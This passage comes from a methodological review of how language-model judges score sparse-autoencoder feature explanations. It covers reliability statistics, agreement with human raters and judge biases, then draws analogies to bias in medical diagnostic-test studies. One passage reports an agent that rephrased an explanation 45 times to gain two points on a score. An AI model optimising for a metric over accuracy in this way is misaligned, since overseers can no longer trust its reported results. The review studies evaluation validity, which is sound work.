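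Van der Ben and colleagues also did not have the same judge score the same explanation on the same passages more than once, so some of the changes they attribute to wording may come from randomness in the judge's scoring. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, did include a repetition test, in which GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95 percent intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking.

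### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* mainly claims that pipeline choices account for more of the variance in scores than the design of the SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, its appendix attributes 50 percent to the draw, 38 percent to the corpus and 2 percent to the architecture, though the main text gives 59 percent for the draw. These are shares of the variance from five sources, which excludes lasting differences between features. The claim also compares the combined share of four pipeline choices with the share of one architectural choice.

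Comparing the average scores on Pythia gives a different result. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average score for each kind of change.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Draw | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.321 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Paraphrase | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
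| Architecture | 0.154 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

For detection, architecture moved the average slightly more than the draw did, yet the appendix gives architecture 1 percent of the variance and the draw 20 percent. The pipeline shares therefore seem to include changes in the scores of single features. Architecture's share can't include such changes, because a feature in one dictionary has no matching feature in another. The claim holds for the scores of single features. It also clearly holds for the simulation and purity averages, where the draw caused those unexplained shifts, and for the fuzzing average, where the corpus mattered about four times as much as the architecture. For detection, the corpus moved the average only somewhat more than the architecture did.

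The architectures also ranked differently on different scores. On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.15 below the standard one on simulation and 0.02 above it on detection. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 on detection and the Matryoshka SAE 0.62. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the differences on Apertus as small, but by their own averages and spreads this one is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the usual convention. The gap may not come from the architecture, though, because the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62 in the explainer experiment and 0.70 in the paraphrase experiment, with the same corpus, explainer and judge.

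Van der Ben and colleagues limit their conclusions to the configurations they tested, which covered three architectures, one layer of each model and a single judge. Because they used only one judge, they can't determine whether different judges agree. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short for features that depend on longer contexts.

The corpus results need the most careful interpretation, because a feature may really behave differently in different text. One Pythia feature had an explanation about species of bacteria on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub, and each may be right for its own corpus. Such differences are less likely between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text, but their top tens for simulation also overlapped less than expected by chance.

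### Disagreement between scoring methods

Changing the scoring method also changes how the explanations rank. Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations with several methods. The rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. Embedding scoring turns an explanation and a passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, while surprisal scoring checks whether the explanation helps a model predict the passage. These two methods correlated at 0.79 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.15 with simulation.

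Some of this disagreement has an obvious cause. One feature fires on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters, and its explanation describes it in roughly those terms. The explanation scores 0.97 on fuzzing, where the marked text is either part of a link or most likely not a link at all. It scores 0.19 on simulation, where the judge has to work out which parts of the address activate the feature. Neither score is wrong, because the explanation identifies the right kind of text but not the specific parts that activate the feature.

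Noise could also explain some of the disagreement. If the errors in two scores are independent, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A correlation of 0.75 would then require both reliabilities to be at least 0.56, well above any ICC for fuzzing in the table. But Paulo and colleagues used the same explanations for every method, so an explanation that happened to turn out well could raise all its scores. Their correlations therefore don't show that fuzzing would rank the features the same way after a new draw.

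### Comparing dictionaries and picking features

Using the same corpus, judge and sampling code to compare two dictionaries can cancel a shift that affects every score in a run. This isn't possible for scores from two different papers, where a difference of 0.1 in simulation score could easily come from the sampling.

Noise also makes real differences look smaller, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues for comparisons between groups of people. Under the usual assumptions, a difference measured in standard deviations shrinks by the square root of the reliability:

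$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

At an ICC of 0.18, a true difference of 0.5 would appear as 0.21. The differences between architectures may therefore look small partly because the scores are noisy. Scoring more features makes a small difference easier to detect.

More features don't help someone who wants to pick one of them. That takes more measurements of each feature. The reliability of an average over $m$ independent draws is

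$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m\,\text{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75 on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. For simulation, the estimated ICC was below zero, so the formula gives no usable number.

### A stable score for a wrong explanation

Repeating the measurement reveals only the errors that change from one run to the next. An explanation that is ten times too broad will score well on every draw if the passages where the feature is inactive are always chosen at random. Similarly, if the way a program marks fuzzing passages contains a cue, that cue will recur in every run.

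Van der Ben and colleagues present one Apertus feature as an example of stability across corpora. These are its explanations, shortened, and their simulation scores:

| Corpus | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | Headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.68 |
| C4 | Physical properties or characteristics of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 |
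| GitHub | Assembly language code | 0.82 |

The scores are fairly steady, but the explanations have almost nothing in common. At most one of them can be a good general account of the feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in BERT neurons, which seemed to have a different clear meaning in each text collection.

### The stability check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. The check repeats the evaluation several times, varying one factor. By default this is the random draw, because it is easy to vary and often caused the most instability. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for the top features is at least 2. The researchers call passing a minimum condition for a reliable comparison and say it doesn't guarantee validity.

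The threshold for lift is too low for choosing individual features. With 250 features, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share fewer than one feature on average. Detection on Pythia passes both parts of the check when the explainer changes, with an ICC of 0.75 and a lift of 2.6, even though nine of the top ten features are different.

Their checklist asks every paper to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
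- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the lift

The checklist omits the judge, which the study held fixed, and the choice of silent passages. Both can change a score considerably, so a paper could complete the checklist and still leave out details another group would need to reproduce its scores.

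## Agreement among judges and with human raters

Even if one judge's scores are stable, another reader might give different answers to the same test. Social scientists check for this problem when they do content analysis. To count how often newspapers describe migration as a threat, for example, they first write down what counts as such a description. Two or more people, called coders, then label the same articles independently, and the researchers report how well the coders agree before relying on the counts. In feature scoring, the explanation serves as the written definition and the judge serves as a coder.

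### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two judges apply the explanation "dates that set a deadline" to 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: yes | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Judge A: no | 14 | 960 | 974 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement, $P_o$, is the share of passages on which both give the same answer, here (13 + 960) / 1,000 = 97.3 percent. That sounds excellent, but deadlines are rare. Two judges who ignored the text and said yes at random, as often as A and B do, would agree on 94.8 percent of passages. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement, $P_e$:

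$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of passages that each judge labels yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the table, kappa is (0.973 − 0.948) / (1 − 0.948), or about 0.48 when computed from the unrounded inputs.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2\,n_1 n_0}{n(n-1)}$$

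$D_o$ is the share of passages on which the judges disagree, and $D_e$ is the share expected if someone shuffled all the labels. The second formula is for two coders and yes-or-no labels, with $n_1$ yeses and $n_0$ noes among $n$ labels. The table has 53 yeses and 1,947 noes, so $D_e$ is 0.052 and alpha is also 0.48. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it also handles several coders, missing labels and graded scales. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed it, advises content analysts to aim for 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.8.

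### When one answer is rare

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. They objected that kappa depends on how common each answer is as well as on how accurate the coders are. Suppose two coders judge whether passages contain a deadline, and each gets 2 percent wrong, independently of each other and of the right answer. They agree on 96 percent of passages however many contain a deadline. But kappa is 0.92 if half the passages contain one, and 0.48 if only 2 percent do.

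The drop is only partly an artefact, though. When 2 percent of passages contain a deadline and a coder errs on 2 percent of passages, about half of that coder's yeses are wrong. Percent agreement doesn't show this, and it matters to anyone who wants to know which passages contain a deadline.

Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

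$$P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the average share of yeses. For the table, chance agreement falls from 0.948 to 0.052, and AC1 is 0.97. This removes the paradox, but it makes AC1 too insensitive to disagreement about rare features. If judge B had answered no to all 1,000 passages, AC1 would still be 0.97, while kappa would be zero.

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for yes and no answers. Positive agreement is twice the number of joint yeses divided by all the yeses from both judges, which gives 26 / 53 = 0.49. Negative agreement, computed the same way from the noes, is 0.99. Positive agreement is also the F1-score of one judge when the other's answers are treated as correct, so it suits rare features for the same reason F1 does. Readers can compute any of these measures if a study publishes the four counts.

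### Comparisons with people

Several groups have compared automated scores with human judgments. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *C2R* for a new way of training SAEs, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* for an SAE that takes input from several layers of a network. OpenAI, Paulo and colleagues, and He and colleagues made such comparisons earlier.

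| Study | Sample | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 neurons | Contractors wrote and evaluated explanations | People's explanations were better than GPT-4's |
| Paulo and colleagues | 81 explanations, 700 passages | Graded how well the explanation fitted each passage, from 1 to 4 | Rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection |
| He and colleagues | Some of 768 features | Reread the strongest passages | About a tenth had no pattern, as in GPT-4o's grades |
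| Shi and colleagues | 100 features | Sorted features into three categories and graded them from 1 to 5 | Similar shares in each category; most grades less than 2 apart |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 features, 450 predictions per person | Three annotators wrote explanations and predicted firings | 97.3% match; correlation of 0.74 between scores |

The 97.3 percent match probably corresponds to a much higher kappa than the same figure did for the two invented judges. Jin and colleagues report neither kappa nor the share of yes answers, but about five of the 15 passages in their sample prompt fit the explanation. If a third of all the answers were yes, kappa would be about 0.94. This estimate applies to a test set in which the feature fires on many of the passages. In ordinary text, where yes answers are rare, the same rate of disagreement would give a far lower kappa.

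The annotators and GPT-5-mini also used different explanations. Each annotator studied a feature's activating passages, wrote an explanation and used it to predict which of 15 new passages would make the feature fire. GPT-5-mini made its predictions from an explanation written by a language model. The match is therefore between two whole processes, each of which includes writing the explanation as well as predicting from it.

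Close agreement can even mean that the annotators and the model were both wrong. The SAEs in the check had average scores of about 0.92, so if the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 8 percent of the passages. The annotators disagreed with it on only 2.7 percent, so they must then have repeated at least two-thirds of its mistakes. This is probably because the annotators and the explainer had seen the same activating passages and drawn the same mistaken conclusion about the feature. In that case, most of the errors came from the explanations, which the judge applied much as a person would.

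The correlation of 0.74 is lower than one might expect from the match rate because the scores varied little between features. Each score is based on 15 passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.067. If each of the roughly 12 disagreements per annotator fell on a different feature, a correlation of 0.74 would imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.06, less than the change from a single answer. The correlations for the three annotators ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, which is unsurprising with 30 features.

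Shi and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Suppose a person and GPT-4o each call 60 of 100 features low-level, 30 high-level and 10 undiscernible. Their shares are identical, but if they choose independently, they would be expected to agree on only 46 features, for a kappa of zero. The grades are also weak evidence because the features averaged more than 4.4 out of 5. Most grades were therefore 4 or 5, and two raters who chose randomly between 4 and 5 would never differ by 2. He and colleagues also compare shares, so the tenth of features in which people saw no pattern may not be the tenth that GPT-4o graded lowest.

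Paulo and colleagues compared grades and scores for the same explanations, which is more informative. They averaged each explanation's grades over at least five passages. With 81 explanations, fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.79, and detection's interval is roughly 0.42 to 0.72, so fuzzing's lead may be due to chance. The correlations for embedding and surprisal scoring, 0.32 and 0.34, are clearly lower. How good a correlation of 0.69 is depends on how well two people agree on the same scale. If the averaged grades had a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect score could not correlate with them above 0.77.

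The scale also limits what the comparison can detect. Its options range from the explanation being unrelated to the text to it describing the activation of the tokens, which suits passages on which the feature fires. "Dates" would get a good grade for the deadline feature on such passages, because each passage contains a date. People who grade this way favour broad explanations, as several scoring formulas do, and a high correlation would not reveal the shared preference.

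OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did. Atkinson and Feucht report that judges improved with model size but still fell short of human performance when people evaluated them. Those findings date from 2023 and concern simulation, the hardest of the scoring tasks.

To isolate judge error, several people would have to apply the judge's explanation to each of the judge's test passages, so that their agreement with each other is also known. Jin and colleagues compared answers passage by passage but let the explanations differ, while Paulo and colleagues kept the explanations the same but compared averages. Combining the two designs would measure how often $J$ differs from $E$.

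### Judges that share their errors

When human ratings are scarce, agreement between two language models may not be a good substitute, because models that learned from similar text with similar methods may make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ratings of chatbot answers in Indian languages. Five language models and three people rated the same 1,182 answers for linguistic acceptability, hallucinations (invented content) and task quality (whether the answer met checkable requirements).

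| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Correlation of the shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The first three columns of figures are average correlations between pairs of raters. On the first two rubrics, judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but much less with people. Random error alone can't produce that pattern. If judges and people all tracked the same quality and differed only through independent errors, the judge–person correlation would be the geometric mean of the other two. The last column divides the observed correlation by that value:

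$$r_{\text{shared}} = \frac{r_{JP}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{PP}}}$$

It estimates how closely the judges' shared opinion matches people's shared opinion. The two are close on task quality, but on linguistic acceptability the judges have a common tendency that people don't share.

Averaging the scores of several judges removes only the errors that differ between them, so the errors they share remain. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of one to five judges with the average of two people, and compared a third person with the same average. For linguistic acceptability, their angles convert to correlations of about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five and a projected 0.40 for an unlimited panel of such judges, compared with 0.43 for the third person. On task quality, two judges were enough to do better than the third person.

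The gap was wider in a second dataset, on health advice. When raters chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.45 among judges but 0.13 between judges and people.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found a similar split in legal analysis. Three senior law students and three language models rated GPT-5.4's reasoning about 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models' ratings were internally consistent but aligned only weakly with the students'. Raina and colleagues call the models reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Yet both groups' average ratings put the three prompting methods in the same order for comprehensiveness and for conciseness. Judges can apparently rank a few methods as people do even when they misjudge individual answers.

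Neither study involved feature explanations. A judge can almost objectively check whether a text fits an explanation such as "names of rivers", so detection with it probably resembles the task-quality rubric. "Formal tone" requires more interpretation, so the other two rubrics may be a better guide for explanations like it.

Two judges can agree on differences between SAEs that are specific to one training run. Jin and colleagues scored five kinds of SAE with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5. Both judges ranked the SAEs in the same order, and their scores for individual features correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. Jin and colleagues took this as confirmation that the rankings were consistent. But when they trained four of the SAEs five times each, the Matryoshka SAE moved from last of the four to a tie for first, and the four average scores were within 0.002 of each other.

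### Self-preference, position and length

Research has found several recurring biases in language model judges. They can favour text from their own model or a closely related one (self-preference), answers because of their position in the prompt (position bias), and longer answers (length bias). All three are easiest to picture when a judge grades texts directly, as in rubric scoring of explanations. In detection and fuzzing, a judge can't raise an explanation's score just by favouring it, but a bias can still affect how the judge interprets the explanation or which passages it picks.

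Self-preference could enter if a model understands its own phrasing better than another model's. To measure it, researchers could have models A and B each explain the same features and score both sets of explanations on the same passages. With the explainer as the first letter and the judge as the second, the effect is

$$\frac{(S_{AA}+S_{BB})-(S_{AB}+S_{BA})}{2}$$

A stricter judge or a better explainer changes both brackets equally, so its effect cancels out. Delisle and Tan swapped the roles of Qwen and Mistral but had neither model judge its own explanations, so their design avoids self-preference but does not measure it. Van der Ben and colleagues came closest to testing it when they changed the paraphraser, which lowered the reliability of purity but hardly affected detection and simulation. For purity, the judge may have handled its own model's wording more consistently. In the health-advice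 data, Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges rated answers from their own model family no differently than other judges did.

Position bias remains largely untested for feature explanations. A judge that receives 14 numbered passages might pick early numbers more readily than late ones. SAEBench shuffles the passages, which keeps this bias from favouring passages where the feature fires on average, but the bias still adds noise to each feature's score. Scoring the same passages in several orders would measure this noise, but van der Ben and colleagues didn't vary the order.

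Paulo and colleagues consider shorter explanations generally more useful, but point out that the scoring methods don't account for length. Zhang and Wang tested longer explanations to examine the gap between dominant and other features. They did not test whether a judge does better or worse with a longer version of the same explanation.

### Instructions to read generously

A judge's instructions can bias its scores. Jin and colleagues instruct the judge to try "not to be overly specific" when interpreting the explanation. Their sample explanation is about round or circular shapes, and one test passage mentions the eleventh round of a sports season. A generous reader might count that passage as a match, though a strict one would not.

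Lenient judging hides the fact that an explanation is too narrow. Given the explanation "closing dates for applications", a lenient judge might also accept a passage about a rent deadline. The feature does fire on that passage, so the score rises even though the explanation doesn't cover it. Leniency would normally cause some false alarms too, but randomly chosen passages where the feature doesn't fire are seldom close enough to the explanation for the judge to accept them. A test with random negatives therefore favors lenient judges.

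The human check can't reveal this effect because Jin and colleagues gave the annotators nearly the same instruction as the model, so both could be too generous and still agree closely.

### Explanations by experts

Experts' explanations scored badly in one experiment, as they would if judges misread careful explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE from three sources: EleutherAI's delphi software, an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, and a group of interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia to try out prompts and change the features' values. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and judged all three sets.

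| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' explanation had the highest average of the three scores for only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence of a ceiling on the score, since many SAE features may have no clean description, however good the explainer. A ceiling could explain why the agent and delphi nearly tied, but not why the experts scored far below both. Even on the five features that fired mostly on a single token, where a short description should work, the experts averaged 70 percent and delphi 90 percent.

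Alternatively, the judge may have failed to apply the experts' explanations, and the scores for one feature are good evidence of this. Delphi's explanation, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5 percent in detection, so nearly all the test passages where the feature fired must have contained that phrase. The expert's explanation also covered "so far", along with "thus far" and "to date". Those two phrases rarely appear in random passages where the feature doesn't fire, so a careful reader should have scored about as well with the expert's explanation, but the judge scored 59 percent.

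For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55 percent in detection, against 85.5 percent for delphi's description of the input. The test is more at fault than the judge, because in detection the judge must identify which passages activate the feature, and the expert had described what the feature predicts.

The experts' explanations may still have been worse in some ways. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered them better by five criteria of their own, including coverage of weak activations and clear boundaries, but didn't measure precision or recall with independent readers. An explanation full of qualifications can be true but hard for anyone to use. The near-equal embedding scores, which involve no judge, suggest that the experts had at least found the right topics, but this evidence is weak because embedding scores correlated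 least with people's grades in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues.

Other comparisons had different results. OpenAI's contractors did better than GPT-4, and EleutherAI found that people and language models produced similar explanations. In the newer experiment, the experts aimed for completeness, while the agent optimised for the score. On one feature, the agent made 45 attempts at rephrasing its explanation to gain two percentage points. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation outperformed both delphi and the agent. If a few people applied the experts' explanations to the same test passages, their results would show how much of the gap was due to the judge.

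### Consensus in place of a right answer

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, apply the idea of agreement among coders to the explainers. Their system has three language models explain each feature, splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. With $N$ explainers, the consensus score is

$$S = \frac1N\sum_k \frac{|E_k|-1}{N-1}\,W_k$$

where $|E_k|$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group $k$. $W_k$ is the total weight of the group's phrases, and each explainer's phrases have a total weight of 1. The score is 1 when all three explainers contribute to every group, and 0 when no two have anything in common.

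If all three explainers describe the deadline feature as "dates", the consensus score is 1. If two write "dates that set a deadline" and the third writes something unrelated, the score is 0.33, so a broad explanation shared by all three scores higher than the right one shared by two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because of shared biases, and they add fuzzing, detection and embedding scores as a further check. One of the three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, is also the judge for fuzzing and detection. Kim and colleagues mention the risk that it favors its own explanations and argue that yes-or-no tasks reduce this risk, but they did not test for such a preference.

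In a case study, three interpretability experts used the system to sort the 16,384 features of one SAE into five categories, such as well explained, badly explained in a particular way, or noisy. Each expert labelled about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, but only 33 features were labelled by more than one expert.

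Kim and colleagues then compared several ways of labelling 233 features with a set of reference labels, using macro-F1, the average of the F1-scores for the five categories. Labels based only on the automated scores and similarity measures scored 0.36. The three experts' individual labels scored 0.37 to 0.41, and their combined labels scored 0.62. The score-based method labelled 58 percent of the noisy features as well-explained, partly because it accepted explanations with an average score above 0.35, which is lower than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

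Most of the gain from combining experts came from replacing the classifier's labels with handmade ones. The experts' handmade labels alone scored 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Majority voting among the experts added a net nine correct labels.

The reference labels aren't independent of the system either. One of the researchers assigned them after consulting labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8, and both the researcher and the model worked from the display the experts had used. That display can influence a reader, as it did when one expert looked at the explainers' consensus before reading the passages and later reversed three labels. The two experts who read the passages first showed no such effect.

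## Study design lessons from medical diagnosis

The researcher who wrote the reference labels for DECODE consulted a language model's labels first. Medical researchers call this fault review bias. It is one of several faults that make a diagnostic test look better than it is, and most of them have a counterpart in explanation scoring.

### How medicine tests a test

To measure the accuracy of a test, called the index test, researchers give it to a group of patients and compare the results with a reference standard, the best available method of finding out who has the disease. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, use the example of PIOPED, a study of lung scans for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Its 731 patients had a lung scan as the index test and an X-ray of the lung arteries as the reference standard.

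Explanation scoring fits this scheme in two ways, depending on whether the researcher is evaluating the explanation or the judge.

| In medicine | Scoring an explanation | Validating a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Passage | Passage |
| Index test | The judge's answer, given the explanation | The judge's answer, given the explanation |
| Disease | The feature fires ($F$) | The passage fits the explanation ($E$) |
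| Reference standard | The recorded activation | Labels from careful readers |
| Prevalence | Firing rate | Share of passages that fit the explanation |

The way researchers choose patients limits what they can measure. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of three warning signs of an abscess near the spine. The study compared 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 who had back pain but no abscess. Five of the first group and one of the second had all three signs, so the study reported that 83 percent of patients with all three signs have an abscess. But that figure depends on the researchers' choice to include two patients without an abscess for every patient with one. If 1 percent of patients with back pain had an abscess, about 9 percent of those with all three signs would have one.

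A detection test with 100 firing and 100 silent passages has the same design as a case–control study in medicine. Researchers must reweight the precision from either one to the real prevalence before they can use it. In a cross-sectional study, researchers instead take patients as they come, for example everyone who arrives with back pain.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein examined why many tests that first seemed promising had proved worthless. One reason was that the studies had covered too narrow a range of patients, a fault now called spectrum bias. One of their two examples was a test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood. According to Jaeschke and colleagues, 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer had raised levels, while healthy people had much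 lower ones. The test was much less accurate in later studies of people with earlier-stage cancer or other bowel disorders, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis.

Top-and-random sampling has the same design. The strongest activations correspond to the advanced cancers, and random passages to the healthy people. Weak activations correspond to early cancers, and near misses such as "she was born on 30 June" to the other bowel disorders.

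In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why the range matters. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood sugar in diabetes, so a small measurement error can misclassify people near the cut-off. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent when researchers compare clinic patients with orthopaedic patients. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72 percent and its specificity 92 percent. If a tenth of patients are infected, a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection using the first figures, but 50 percent using the second.

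Activations are continuous too. SAEBench's threshold counts a window at 1.1 percent of the feature's maximum as firing, but not one at 0.9 percent. A short explanation is unlikely to distinguish the two.

A few hard cases among the unaffected patients can noticeably lower a test's measured specificity. Kohn and colleagues describe a blood test for acute heart failure whose 842 unaffected patients included 72 with a chronic heart condition. The test's specificity was 76 percent, and it would have been about 82 percent without those 72. The closest measurement for features is the drop in AUC that Delisle and Tan found when they replaced random passages with near misses.

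Leaving out unclear cases has a similar effect. In two studies of bedside ultrasound for leg clots, with 146 patients in total, the test found every clot. In a third study, with 183 patients, it found 70 percent. The third study enrolled consecutive patients and made the operator decide on unclear scans, while the first two may have left such scans out. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test of neuron explanations. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a judge tested only on the remaining sentences would seem more accurate than it is.

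Researchers can measure the effect by removing borderline cases and checking how accuracy changes. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* did this for antibody tests, removing the 241 samples with middling antibody levels and recalculating accuracy on the 615 clear-cut ones. Anyone with a judge's answers for the whole activation range could do the same without calling the judge again.

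### Checking only some of the results

Partial verification means the result of the index test affects who gets the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme case, a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendixes removed. The pain had a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 5 percent, which makes it look useless. But children without the pain seldom had the operation, so the study left most of them out.

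In PIOPED, 92 percent of patients with more suspicious scans had the X-ray of the arteries, compared with 69 percent of those with less suspicious scans. In the less suspicious group, 150 patients had no X-ray or one that nobody could interpret. The researchers followed them for a year without treating them, and none developed a clot. If the two more suspicious grades of scan count as positive, including these 150 patients as clot-free raises the specificity from 52 to 63 percent.

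Researchers scoring an explanation can look up the feature's activation on every passage, so they don't need to leave any unchecked. Even so, scoring with generated text checks only passages that the explanation covers, and rubric grading checks only passages on which the feature fires.

People checking a judge are more tempted to make this mistake, because reading is slow and the passages a judge marks as fitting are more interesting than the rest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages fit an explanation. The judge marks 150 of these as fitting, along with 150 that don't fit. A reader checks all 300 marked passages but only a random tenth of the other 9,700.

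| | All passages | Checked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Fits, judge says yes | 150 | 150 |
| Fits, judge says no | 50 | 5 |
| Doesn't fit, judge says yes | 150 | 150 |
| Doesn't fit, judge says no | 9,650 | 965 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 97% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 86.5% |

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that, in this case, means counting each checked "no" ten times. It works because the reader picked the noes at random. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if only the test result determines which patients get checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. A reader who checked the noes that looked suspicious would break this condition.

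A related fault, differential verification, is to use one reference standard for positive results and another for negative ones. One study tested for elbow fractures by checking whether patients could straighten the injured arm. All 647 who couldn't had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray and the rest only had follow-up, which can miss a small fracture. A study of a language model judge would have the same fault if people labelled the judge's yeses and a second language model labelled its noes.

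### References that depend on the test

Incorporation bias arises when the test being evaluated helps define the disease. Kohn and colleagues cite a study that reported how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin T.

Review bias is a milder form, in which the person reading one test knows the result of the other. Jaeschke and colleagues point out that once doctors have seen a nodule on a detailed scan, they find it on the plain X-ray where they had missed it before. Similarly, a reader who knows that the feature fired on the rent passage will be more likely to agree that it contains a "date that sets a deadline". Cues in the test items, such as telltale marks in fuzzing passages, also break blinding because they can reveal the correct answer to the judge.

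Using one model family as both explainer and judge is a less direct case. The activations still provide an independent reference for the score, so this isn't incorporation, but the judge may read "dates" in the same narrow sense that the explainer used. It becomes incorporation if the same family also labels whether passages fit the explanation, because the judge is then compared with itself.

Labels from a different model are better, but the two models may share errors. Shared errors can make a test look better than it is, as Kohn and colleagues show with whooping cough. Of 212 patients with a bad cough, 27 had the disease. A genetic test detected ten of them, so its true sensitivity was 37 percent. The usual reference standard, a bacterial culture, detected only eight, and the genetic test was positive for five of those eight. Measured against the culture, the genetic test's sensitivity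 appeared to be 62.5 percent, because both tests tended to miss the same patients. Independent errors in the reference instead make a test look worse than it is.

### The measured size of the effects

Two large surveys measured how much these faults matter. In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues analysed 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, followed with 487 studies from other reviews. Only one of the 487 had none of the faults they looked for. Both groups measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

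$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{Se}}{1-\text{Se}}\times\frac{\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Sp}}$$

The table shows the ratio in studies with a fault divided by the ratio in studies without it, with 95 percent intervals. A value above 1 means the faulty studies reported higher accuracy.

| Fault | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group of controls | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | – |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | – | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
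| Other case–control designs | – | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) |
| Different reference standards | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Partial verification | no consistent effect | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
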